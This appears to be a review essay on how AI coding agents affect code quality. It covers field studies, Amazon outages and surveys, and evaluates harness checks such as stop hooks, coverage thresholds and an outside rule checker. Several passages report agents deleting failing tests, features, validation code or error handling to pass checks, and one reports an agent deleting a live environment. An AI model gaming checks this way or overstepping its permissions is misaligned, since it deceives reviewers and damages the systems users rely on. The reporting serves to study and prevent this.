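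He, Miller and colleagues also tested whether the messier code slowed the projects down later. In their model it did, but too little to explain why the gain from Cursor disappeared. Complexity rose by 42%, and it would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel out the gain. They think many developers probably lost their enthusiasm and stopped using the tool. In months when someone edited the Cursor configuration, the projects still produced more code than expected. This only weakly supports their explanation, because any month with such an edit is one in which someone was working on the project.

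The main threat to the result is that a team may install a new tool in the same week it starts a large feature, which six months of earlier activity can't predict. The burst in the first month would then partly reflect the feature. The configuration file also shows only that somebody set Cursor up, not how much anyone used it. Many of the matched projects may have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with no AI.

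The projects are small, with a median of three contributors, and the data end in August 2025. Cursor's agent features only appeared in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, but the main results hold for projects that adopted Cursor before and after those dates.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of PRs carried the company's "created by AI" label.

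It is less clear how much of that AI caused. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the output of colleagues in the same months, and put the gain at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. However, those methods probably understate a gain that grows with practice. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

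Reverts and unmerged PRs are usual signs of trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of PRs than before, and the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. He, Agarwal and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of PRs that had not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the latest PRs may still have been open when the data ended.

At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix PRs per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. The share of PRs that fix bugs therefore rose by about 44%. The study had no issue-tracker data, so it can't show whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. Some of the increase may also come from clearer titles, because the study sorted PRs partly by title and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

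He, Agarwal and colleagues looked for new bugs in another way, by checking what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written PR. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This check would miss any bug that took longer to appear or that a colleague fixed.

The clearest cost was in code review. The number of PRs more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

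| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Less human review makes the flat revert rate harder to interpret, because people have to notice a defect before they can revert it. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm to quality. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so they consider its gain an upper bound. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and could be due to chance.

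### Ninety days after the merge

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 PRs, made up of the agent PRs in AIDev-pop and 4,027 PRs by people. For each merged PR, he collected the commits that touched the file it changed most over the next 90 days and searched their messages for signs of a revert.

| Author | Merged PRs | Share with a revert within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
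| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

In the table, only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. A single figure for "agents" can mislead because Codex supplies three-quarters of the agent PRs. The five agents together have a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate. Without Codex, the rate is about 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

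The human revert rate of 11.5% is suspiciously high, and the method may explain it. Kraishan's description suggests that a PR counts as reverted if any revert touched its most-changed file, even if that revert undid someone else's work. One revert in a busy file could therefore count against several PRs. This error affects every group, but not necessarily equally.

Also, many of the agent PRs must come from projects outside the human sample. Kraishan took the human PRs from 810 repositories where agents were active too, but those repositories contain only 9,750 agent PRs, and the table has 17,756 from Codex alone. Codex's low rate could partly reflect projects that rarely revert anything, or users who give Codex simpler tasks. Repeating the comparison within the 810 shared repositories would remove the first problem.

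Kraishan also counted later commits per 100 changed lines. Claude Code scored better than people on this measure, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3, mainly because its PRs were much larger. Its median PR had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, while the number of later commits was similar. A later commit may also add a feature rather than repair earlier work.

### Warnings, reverts and fixes count different things

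The three studies use different measures of quality, and each measure misses a different kind of problem.

| Measure | What raises it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner warnings | Suspicious patterns, and simply having more code | Wrong behaviour in tidy code, and protections nobody wrote |
| Reverts | Someone notices a problem and undoes a change | Problems nobody notices, and those repaired with a new change |
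| Later fixes | Someone notices a problem and repairs it | Problems nobody notices, and whether the bug was new or old |

A scanner will probably find nothing wrong with the six-line shop job that can charge a card twice after a crash, and nobody will revert it while it seems to work. If another developer adds an idempotency key months later, the defect could appear only in a count of later fixes that includes other developers' work and covers a long enough period. In Foresight-SWE, the median repair came 88 days after the original change, so a 90-day follow-up would miss almost half of such repairs, and a 14-day follow-up more than half.

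The measures can also give conflicting results within one dataset. Of the Claude Code PRs that Kraishan scanned, 9.5% contained a suspicious security pattern, about twice the human share, yet they were reverted no more often than human PRs. Devin's code had about as many suspicious patterns per line as human code but was reverted more often.

The Cursor study also reports a total, the number of warnings in a project, while the other two mostly report a rate, the share of PRs that went wrong. If a team merges twice as many PRs and the share with defects stays the same, it has twice as many defects to deal with, and its on-call engineers may face more incidents. In the company study, the estimated number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its former level even though reverts fell as a share of PRs.

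The studies disagree about how long the speed gain lasts. In the open-source projects, it was gone after two months, but at the company it was still growing after nine. The company had newer models, unlimited budgets and a public target, and its developers couldn't drop the tools as easily as volunteers can. Any of these could explain the difference.

None of the three studies counted outages or harm to customers. For those, the evidence consists mainly of news reports and surveys.

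### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours in early March 2026. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. The outage was one of four severe incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The note didn't specify which incidents the meeting would discuss, so the article doesn't show that AI caused the six-hour outage. According to Roytburg, the newspaper later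 reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

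The two accounts also differ on whether Amazon introduced a new rule. The Financial Times article says that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. A version reposted on SoylentNews says they "will now require" this, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* calls the requirement new. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools.

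Amazon did tighten its procedures, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report. For 90 days, engineers working on 335 critical systems had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. As described, these rules covered all changes, not just those made with AI, so they are consistent with Amazon's denial.

Neither side is a neutral source. The Financial Times relied on leaked documents that may have been early drafts, and Amazon sells AI coding tools. Without a published postmortem, outsiders can't check which account is right. Even by Amazon's account, the incident is an example of skipped research, because the AI tool's advice came from an old page and nobody checked it against the current system before acting on it.

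In an earlier incident, in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's Kiro agent change a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. The Financial Times reported that a cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon says the event had little impact, and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The fault lay in the agent's permissions, so more tests in its code would not have prevented the outage.

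The reports also omit how many changes engineers made with and without AI. If engineers used AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of the outages caused by changes would involve AI even if AI-assisted changes were as safe as the rest. To show that AI raised the risk, Amazon would have to publish the number of incidents per thousand changes made with AI and per thousand made without it. In November 2026, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*).

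### Why surveys of AI-caused outages are weak evidence

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. 81% of their organisations had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*).

That figure is less alarming than it sounds because small risks compound over a large company's many changes. If one in 6,000 AI-assisted changes caused an incident, a company making 10,000 of them in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one incident. The equivalent figure for human-written code would probably be close to 100%, but the article doesn't report one.

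The answers also depend on what people remember and what they blame. An incident is easy to "link to" AI when AI has been used on most of the code, and a senior manager may know of the incident only from a summary. The leaders said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Few companies record such hours, so these figures are probably guesses.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, got similar answers from technology leaders in the United States. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that a large majority of the leaders' organisations had at least one production failure tied to AI code in six months. It also reports that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical runtime problems as reviewed human code, but doesn't explain how the problems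 were counted. The same leaders rated AI code, at submission, as higher in quality than code written by their own staff.

Undo sells debugging tools and New Relic sells monitoring tools, and each company's survey suggests a need for what it sells. The problem is probably still real, since so many managers report it. But the surveys can't show how often AI-assisted changes fail, or whether they fail more often than other changes. A company could find out by having reviewers trace each incident to the change that caused it, without knowing which changes were AI-assisted. It could then divide the number of incidents from each kind of change by the number of changes of that kind.

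### What a shortcut costs

The break-even rule for reasoning effort also works for other shortcuts. To apply it, a team can add up the minutes that an average change takes:

cost of a change = agent time + review time + (probability of a defect × repair time).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can make a quick change in 10 minutes or a careful one, with more reading and more tests, in 25 minutes. Review takes 20 minutes either way, and repairing a defect takes 120 minutes. The quick change has a defect 30% of the time and the careful one 10%.

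| | Agent | Review | Expected repair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick change | 10 | 20 | 0.30 × 120 = 36 | 66 minutes |
| Careful change | 25 | 20 | 0.10 × 120 = 12 | 57 minutes |

The careful change takes 45 minutes instead of 30, but saves nine minutes on average once later defects are counted. The extra 15 minutes save time overall if they lower the probability of a defect by more than 15 / 120 = 12.5 percentage points, and here they lower it by 20.

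The result is sensitive to all three terms. If the extra tests take a reviewer another 10 minutes to read, the careful change takes 67 minutes, slightly more than the quick one. But a minute of the agent's time rarely takes up a full minute of a person's time. If the developer does other work and attends to the agent for only a fifth of its running time, the careful version takes three extra minutes instead of 15, and needs to lower the probability of a defect by only 2.5 percentage points to break even.

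Repair time is an average, so rare disasters can raise it substantially. If one defect in 100 takes 6,000 minutes of work across several teams and the rest take 120 each, the average is about 179 minutes, and the break-even point falls from 12.5 points to 8.4. A team should also count lost sales and harm to customers, either by converting them into minutes or by recording them in a separate column.

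### Which terms the studies can fill in

No study discussed here measures all the terms for the same changes, and the figures that exist are mostly substitutes.

**Agent time.** The company study reports spending on agents rather than how long they ran. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. The cost per pull request had risen more than tenfold since July 2025.

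AI-written PRs took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other PRs of similar size from the same month. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent PRs in open-source projects merged slightly faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Both figures measure elapsed time, most of which a PR probably spends waiting, rather than the time reviewers spent working on it.

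Kraishan's revert rates, from 6% to 15%, give a rough idea of the probability of a visible defect. They don't show how much extra care would lower that probability. Measuring that would require comparing similar tasks done quickly and done carefully, and none of the three field studies includes such a comparison.

The field studies don't measure repair time. METR's reviewers estimated that patches that had passed their tests would need an average of 26 minutes of work to become mergeable. At that repair time, spending 15 extra minutes on a patch saves time overall only if it lowers the probability of a defect by at least 58 percentage points. Extra care is therefore hard to justify for defects that someone will catch in review. It is much more valuable for defects that reach production, where finding the cause and cleaning up the data may take far longer than the fix.

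A team can collect the missing figures itself. For a few months, it could randomly assign similar requests to the quick or the careful way of working and record how many minutes people spend instructing the agent, reviewing its work and repairing it. It should also spend at least six months tracing each later fix and incident back to the change that caused it, whoever makes the repair.

A team needs more changes to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the defect rate from 30% to 10%, it would need about 60 changes in each group. For a drop from 12% to 9%, it would need about 1,600 in each, which is roughly what 75 developers at the company in the study would produce in a month.

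## Default settings and checks meant to make agents finish the work

Most Claude Code users kept the lower default effort setting in spring 2026, so a default that makes agents test their work would probably affect more code than the same advice in a manual. Developers have proposed requiring a plan before the first edit, writing tests before code, giving agents standing project instructions, requiring a test run before the agent can stop, setting a minimum for test coverage, and using an outside checker. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and the largest gains come from checks that give the agent information it didn't already have.

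The basic loops of Claude Code and Codex let the model end its turn without an outside check. mini-SWE-agent, the harness in BOBA-Bench's main runs, has one line about testing in its default prompt: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that the model decides whether, when and how to do this.

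### A plan before the first edit

In plan mode, an agent can read and search the code but can't change it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source agent, enforces this. The harness gives the model only read-only tools while it plans, so the model can't edit a file even if it ignores its instructions. This guarantees a pause before the first edit, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent reads the right files or follows its plan afterwards. The paper describes the design but doesn't test it.

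Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TDD-Agent* that planning alone made little difference. Three models attempted self-contained programming problems, either with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or by first listing the subtasks. Listing the subtasks changed each model's solve rate by less than one percentage point, raising it for one model and lowering it for two. However, these problems have no codebase to explore, and exploring the codebase is the main purpose of plan mode.

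*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using a small Qwen model. In one version, the agent ranked the likely locations of the bug before editing anything, then made one attempt at each. It solved 210 tasks, compared with 213 when it simply tried again after each attempt. It solved 225 when it chose a new location only after an attempt had failed. All these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support choosing the locations in advance.

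A plan may help more when a person reads it. Many of the failures in BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc began with a requirement that the agent misread or missed, and a user can correct a misreading in the plan before the agent builds on it. Benchmarks without a user can't measure this benefit.

### Tests before code

In test-driven development, the programmer writes a test for the new behaviour, sees it fail, and then writes code until it passes. The failure shows that the test can detect the missing behaviour. Agents seldom work in this order on their own. Goel and colleagues traced 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. The agent wrote at least one surviving test before its last necessary code edit in only 16.7% of the patches, and wrote all the surviving tests after that edit in 52.0%. In the rest, it wrote the first surviving tests in the same step as that edit.

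Telling an agent to write tests first can apparently backfire. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small Qwen model 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. The first was a normal request, the second added instructions for test-driven development, and the third also gave the agent a map from source files to related tests. A program built the map from names, imports and function calls.

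| | Normal request | Test-first instructions | With the map of related tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke a working test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Working tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

A few tasks produce nearly all of the difference in regression rates. In one Django task, the agent broke 4 of 352 working tests after the normal request and all 352 after the test-first instructions. That adds 348 broken tests, more than the whole increase of 237. Similarly, two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests with the map. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the agent broke all 80 tests after the normal request and submitted no patch with the map. About the same number of patches broke at least one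 test in each condition.

Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they suggest that larger models may respond differently. Their results are equally weak evidence that test-first instructions do harm and that the map prevents it. The results do show fairly clearly that the instructions didn't help this model solve more tasks.

Yu and colleagues found that asking a model to write tests before its answer beat the best of the other prompts by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points across three models. They then built an agent around this idea and asked it to fill in 455 missing functions in Python projects. With GPT-5-mini, it passed 78% of the tasks, compared with 61% for mini-SWE-agent. With the two other models, the gain was six to seven points.

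Those gains can't all be attributed to the order of work, because the agent also had different tools and up to ten rounds to run its tests and revise both the tests and the code. The harness made sure that tests existed and ran, whereas the instructions in the study by Alonso and colleagues left both to the model. The task was also easier because the agent knew from the start which function to write.

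Test-first work fails when the test is wrong, for instance because the test and the patch rest on the same misreading, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), test-driven set-ups did better on average than plain ones on 20 web applications with one model. But with other models, wrong test verdicts led the agent to make needless repairs and use up its feedback budget before it reached the real defects.

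An agent can also get much of the benefit without writing the test first. Mohsin and colleagues ran each of the agent's tests twice, once with the patch and once without it. A test that passed both times had not detected the bug, so it didn't count. A search that used this check solved 264 of the 500 tasks. Without the unpatched run, the search solved 237, about the same as eight plain attempts per task (234). Checking that the test fails without the patch therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, and an agent can do this after writing the code.

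### Do more tests improve results?

Chen and colleagues tested whether writing more tests helps an agent solve more tasks. They first compared six models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in many other ways, the researchers then varied the instructions given to the same model. They instructed two models with room to write more tests to create a new test file, and two that often wrote tests not to create one.

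| Model and instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

More tests didn't measurably improve the results. GPT-5.2 followed the new instruction in nearly every task, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. None of the four changes was statistically significant. Tests may still help, since both models that wrote fewer tests also solved slightly fewer tasks. Their combined loss was 22 out of 1,000, which would happen by chance roughly one time in seven if the runs were independent. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points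 to a gain of 1.2.

Each task had only one run per condition, and some of the original runs used an older release of the harness. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line.

The content of the test files helps explain why writing more of them made so little difference. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four times as many statements that printed a value as assertions in the tasks it solved. A printed value helps only if the agent notices that it is wrong. Checks for a range, an approximate value or an expected error together made up only 4–9% of assertions across five models, which means that few of these tests checked what happens when something fails.

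SWE-bench also grades each patch only once, so it gives no credit for a test that would catch a later regression. In BOBA-Bench, keeping the tests from earlier requests in the project helped the agents with later requests.

Improving the tests that agents write is more promising than adding more of them. Mohsin and colleagues trained a model with rewards for writing tests that reject wrong patches, which raised the median number of assertions per test from 0 to 11. When the untrained model wrote the patches and the trained model only tested them, the share of solved tasks rose from 31.9% to 36.5%, because the system chose better among the patches. The trained model still accepted about a quarter of the wrong patches that other systems had written.

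### Standing project instructions

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are text files in a repository that contain instructions for agents. A team might use one to require a test for every new command. The file takes little effort to write, but the harness doesn't enforce its instructions.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that these instruction files did not generally improve task success, according to a summary in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026). Agents followed the instructions, but the files raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. A rule such as "add a test for every command" could still be worth having, because benchmarks that count solved tasks do not measure whether agents follow it.

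Long instructions may reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. When Alonso and colleagues cut their instruction file from 107 lines to 20, the share of solved tasks rose from 12% to 50%. Those figures probably come from different sets of tasks, because the later tests used ten tasks and 12% of ten isn't a whole number. If the earlier set had 25 tasks, 12% would be three, compared with six for the same agent without the file. It's plausible that shorter instructions help a small model, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

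Agents may also follow instructions less as a session gets longer. Bui calls this "instruction fade-out", and OpenDev counters it with short reminders when the agent is about to make a decision. Instructions can also have side effects even when they don't fade. The prompts for foresight helped two models avoid hidden defects but made a third fail more of its original tasks.

A project file is most likely to help when it contains facts the agent can't guess, such as the command that runs the tests or a rule that every payment needs an idempotency key. A general instruction like "write robust code" adds very little.

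### Hooks that run the tests before an agent may stop

A stop hook, the script that runs when an agent tries to end its turn, can make passing the tests a condition for finishing. A simple version looks like this:

```
before the task:
    old_failures = run_suite()

when the agent tries to stop:
    new_failures = run_suite() - old_failures
    if new_failures is empty: allow the stop
    else if attempts < 3:     send back the names of the failed tests
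    else:                     stop and report the failures to the user
```

Many projects have tests that already fail, and without the first run, the hook would count those failures against the agent. The first run also keeps the agent from dismissing a new failure as an old one, as agents in FeatureArc did without checking. The limit on attempts stops an agent from running forever on a problem it can't solve.

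Mohsin and colleagues tried a weaker hook that gave the agent an instruction but no test results. Each time the agent submitted a patch, the harness prompted it to assume the patch was wrong and look for the fault, up to three times. The agent took 4.6 times as many steps as one that made a single attempt, and it solved 184 of 500 tasks compared with 189. Between 78% and 85% of the extra reviews changed no code.

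In BOBA-Bench, by contrast, even the bare failure message raised the completion rate, because it came from hidden tests. A hook that runs the project's own test suite falls between the two, because it reports real failures but only in behaviour that someone has already tested. The shop job with no crash recovery would pass unless a test stopped it midway.

Agents can also pass the hook by removing the failing test. Dipongkor and colleagues studied Java pull requests in which the agent's test changes added no coverage, even though the existing tests left some lines unrun. In these pull requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Some deletions were surely right, since obsolete features don't need tests, so the hook should list deleted and weakened tests for a reviewer instead of simply forbidding such changes.

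Checking code that is already correct takes extra steps and can lead an agent to break it. In *Termination Lag* (2026), agents spent 48–63% of their steps after the first correct patch on verification, and 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it. A hook should let the agent stop when the tests pass, without prompting another check.

### A coverage threshold that lets untested failure paths through

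A coverage threshold blocks a change unless tests run at least a given share of its new lines. One threshold for the whole change can hide exactly the lines that matter when something goes wrong. Suppose a change has 40 executable lines:

| Type of line | Lines | Lines that tests run | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary code | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Error handling | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole change | 40 | 28 | 70% |

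A 70% threshold passes this change, although no test has run any of its error handling. A separate threshold for those lines catches it:

```
whole_change   = 28 / 40    # 70%, passes
error_handling =  0 / 10    #  0%, fails
allow the merge only if both reach 70%
```

To pass, the tests would have to run at least seven of the ten error-handling lines.

Raising the single threshold works only if error handling makes up a large part of the change. With no error handling tested,

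highest possible coverage = 1 − share of lines that handle errors.

Coverage here is 75%, so a threshold of 80% would block the change. But in the data from Dipongkor and colleagues, only about 6% of the added lines in either language were labelled as try-catch or as raising an error. A change with that mix could reach about 94% coverage without any tests of failures.

The true share of error handling is higher, because those labels miss some lines inside catch blocks. A gate should count everything inside a catch block. It should also count the statements that raise errors, because tests missed 67.5% of them in Java and 82.3% in Python.

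An agent can avoid the separate threshold by deleting the error-handling code. Deleting all ten lines raises coverage of the whole change from 70% to 28 / 30 = 93% and leaves no lines for the second threshold to measure. A change that calls an outside service but contains no error handling should therefore go to a reviewer or a fault-injection test. Mutation testing is still needed to find out whether the tests check anything, because neither threshold measures that.

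A team that introduces a threshold should also expect it to block many changes at first. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues measured, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. The researchers recommend that, before submitting a change, agents check which of its lines no test runs, but didn't try this.

### An outside checker that knows the project's rules

Code can break some requirements without failing any tests. For example, a project may forbid its data layer from importing web code because that would make the two hard to change separately. In November 2026, Wynter published a trial of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports violations of such rules.

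Wynter's team planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects in five languages. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind. Most broke a project rule, for example by writing to the console where the project bans it or by leaving out a required test. Each of three Claude models worked on every pull request in Claude Code, five times with the checker's findings and five times without them, for 125 runs per model in each condition. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code for it.

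| Out of 125 runs | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired, working alone | 32 (26%) | 57 (46%) | 56 (45%) |
| Repaired, with the checker | 86 (69%) | 113 (90%) | 116 (93%) |
| New file or other feature removed, working alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| The same, with the checker | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with its deletion check turned off | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Average cost per change, alone / with the checker | $0.18 / $0.42 | $0.06 / $0.17 | $0.91 / $1.73 |

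The percentages are shares of runs, not of the 31 defects. A run counts as repaired only if every planted defect in the pull request is gone, the code compiles and the feature still exists.

The condition about the feature matters because an agent can remove a defect by deleting the file that contains it. If a pull request adds a file that imports web code into the data layer, and the agent deletes that file, a scoring program that searches only for the forbidden import will find nothing wrong, even though the feature is gone too. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 working alone would have scored 80%, because it removed the defect in 100 of its 125 runs, but in 44 of those 100 it did so by removing a feature.

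CodeAssure also reports when an agent has removed a file that the pull request added. With that report turned off, feature removals rose for all three models, which suggests that the report works. The report doesn't cover behaviour removed from a file that remains. In 21 Python runs across the study, the agent satisfied a rule about imports by deleting a validation function.

The checker helped most with rules that weren't visible in the code. Without it, the models repaired visible defects in nearly every run, but they repaired violations of architecture rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. With the checker's findings, they repaired those violations in 35 to 45 runs. Sixteen runs still left a defect in place despite the findings, most often because the agent hadn't added a required test, which happened in ten of them.

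A checker can also narrow what an agent looks at. In one pull request, a change had broken four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku repaired only that call in four of five runs, whereas it repaired all four in every run without CodeAssure.

Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, the company that makes the checker. The same team planted the defects and wrote the scoring program, and the checker already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. As precautions, the team wrote the defects and a specification for detecting each one before the first run, kept the checker out of the scoring program, and published the outcome of every run. However, it added two of the rules for what counts as removing a feature after reviewing scored runs. It then rescored every run, and nine changed from "repaired" to "feature removed". The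 agents' changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can recompute the statistics more easily than they can check the scoring.

The two conditions also differed in more than whether agents received the checker's findings. The agents working alone got a general instruction to review the change and fix problems, while the others got a list of problems and, if any remained, a second session. Agents can normally compile code and run tests, but none could in this trial. The gains are too large to dismiss, but the trial mainly shows that agents can repair a violation once told where it is. It doesn't show how much of the gain a written list of the same rules would have produced. Adding a group of agents with that list and no checker would show this.

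General-purpose checks did much worse. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found 8 of the 31 defects, mostly because they lacked the projects' rules. Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet the comments from GitHub Copilot's code review in its default configuration. Haiku's repair rate was 32% and Sonnet's was 46%, neither significantly better than when working alone. Senior sign-off likewise requires a reviewer who knows something the agent missed.

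An outside checker can also prevent unnecessary changes. On five pull requests without a planted defect, agents working alone changed code in 66 of 75 runs. With the checker, which had nothing to report, they changed no code. The difference in instructions may explain part of this, since telling an agent to "fix any problems" may imply that there are some.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust took 11 days in July 2026. A port is unusually well suited to outside checks because the old program already defines the correct behaviour. Bun also had a test suite that predated the new code, so the tests couldn't contain a misunderstanding that arose during the port. Tests of a JavaScript runtime can be written in JavaScript, which lets the same tests run against both versions.

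Few requests to a coding agent come with such a test suite. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so someone has to decide what it should do when a call fails and write a test for that behavior. Even in a port, error handling that the old tests never ran could disappear without causing any test to fail. Judging reliability would require counting the bugs users found in the months before and after the switch, because the eleven-day figure measures only speed.
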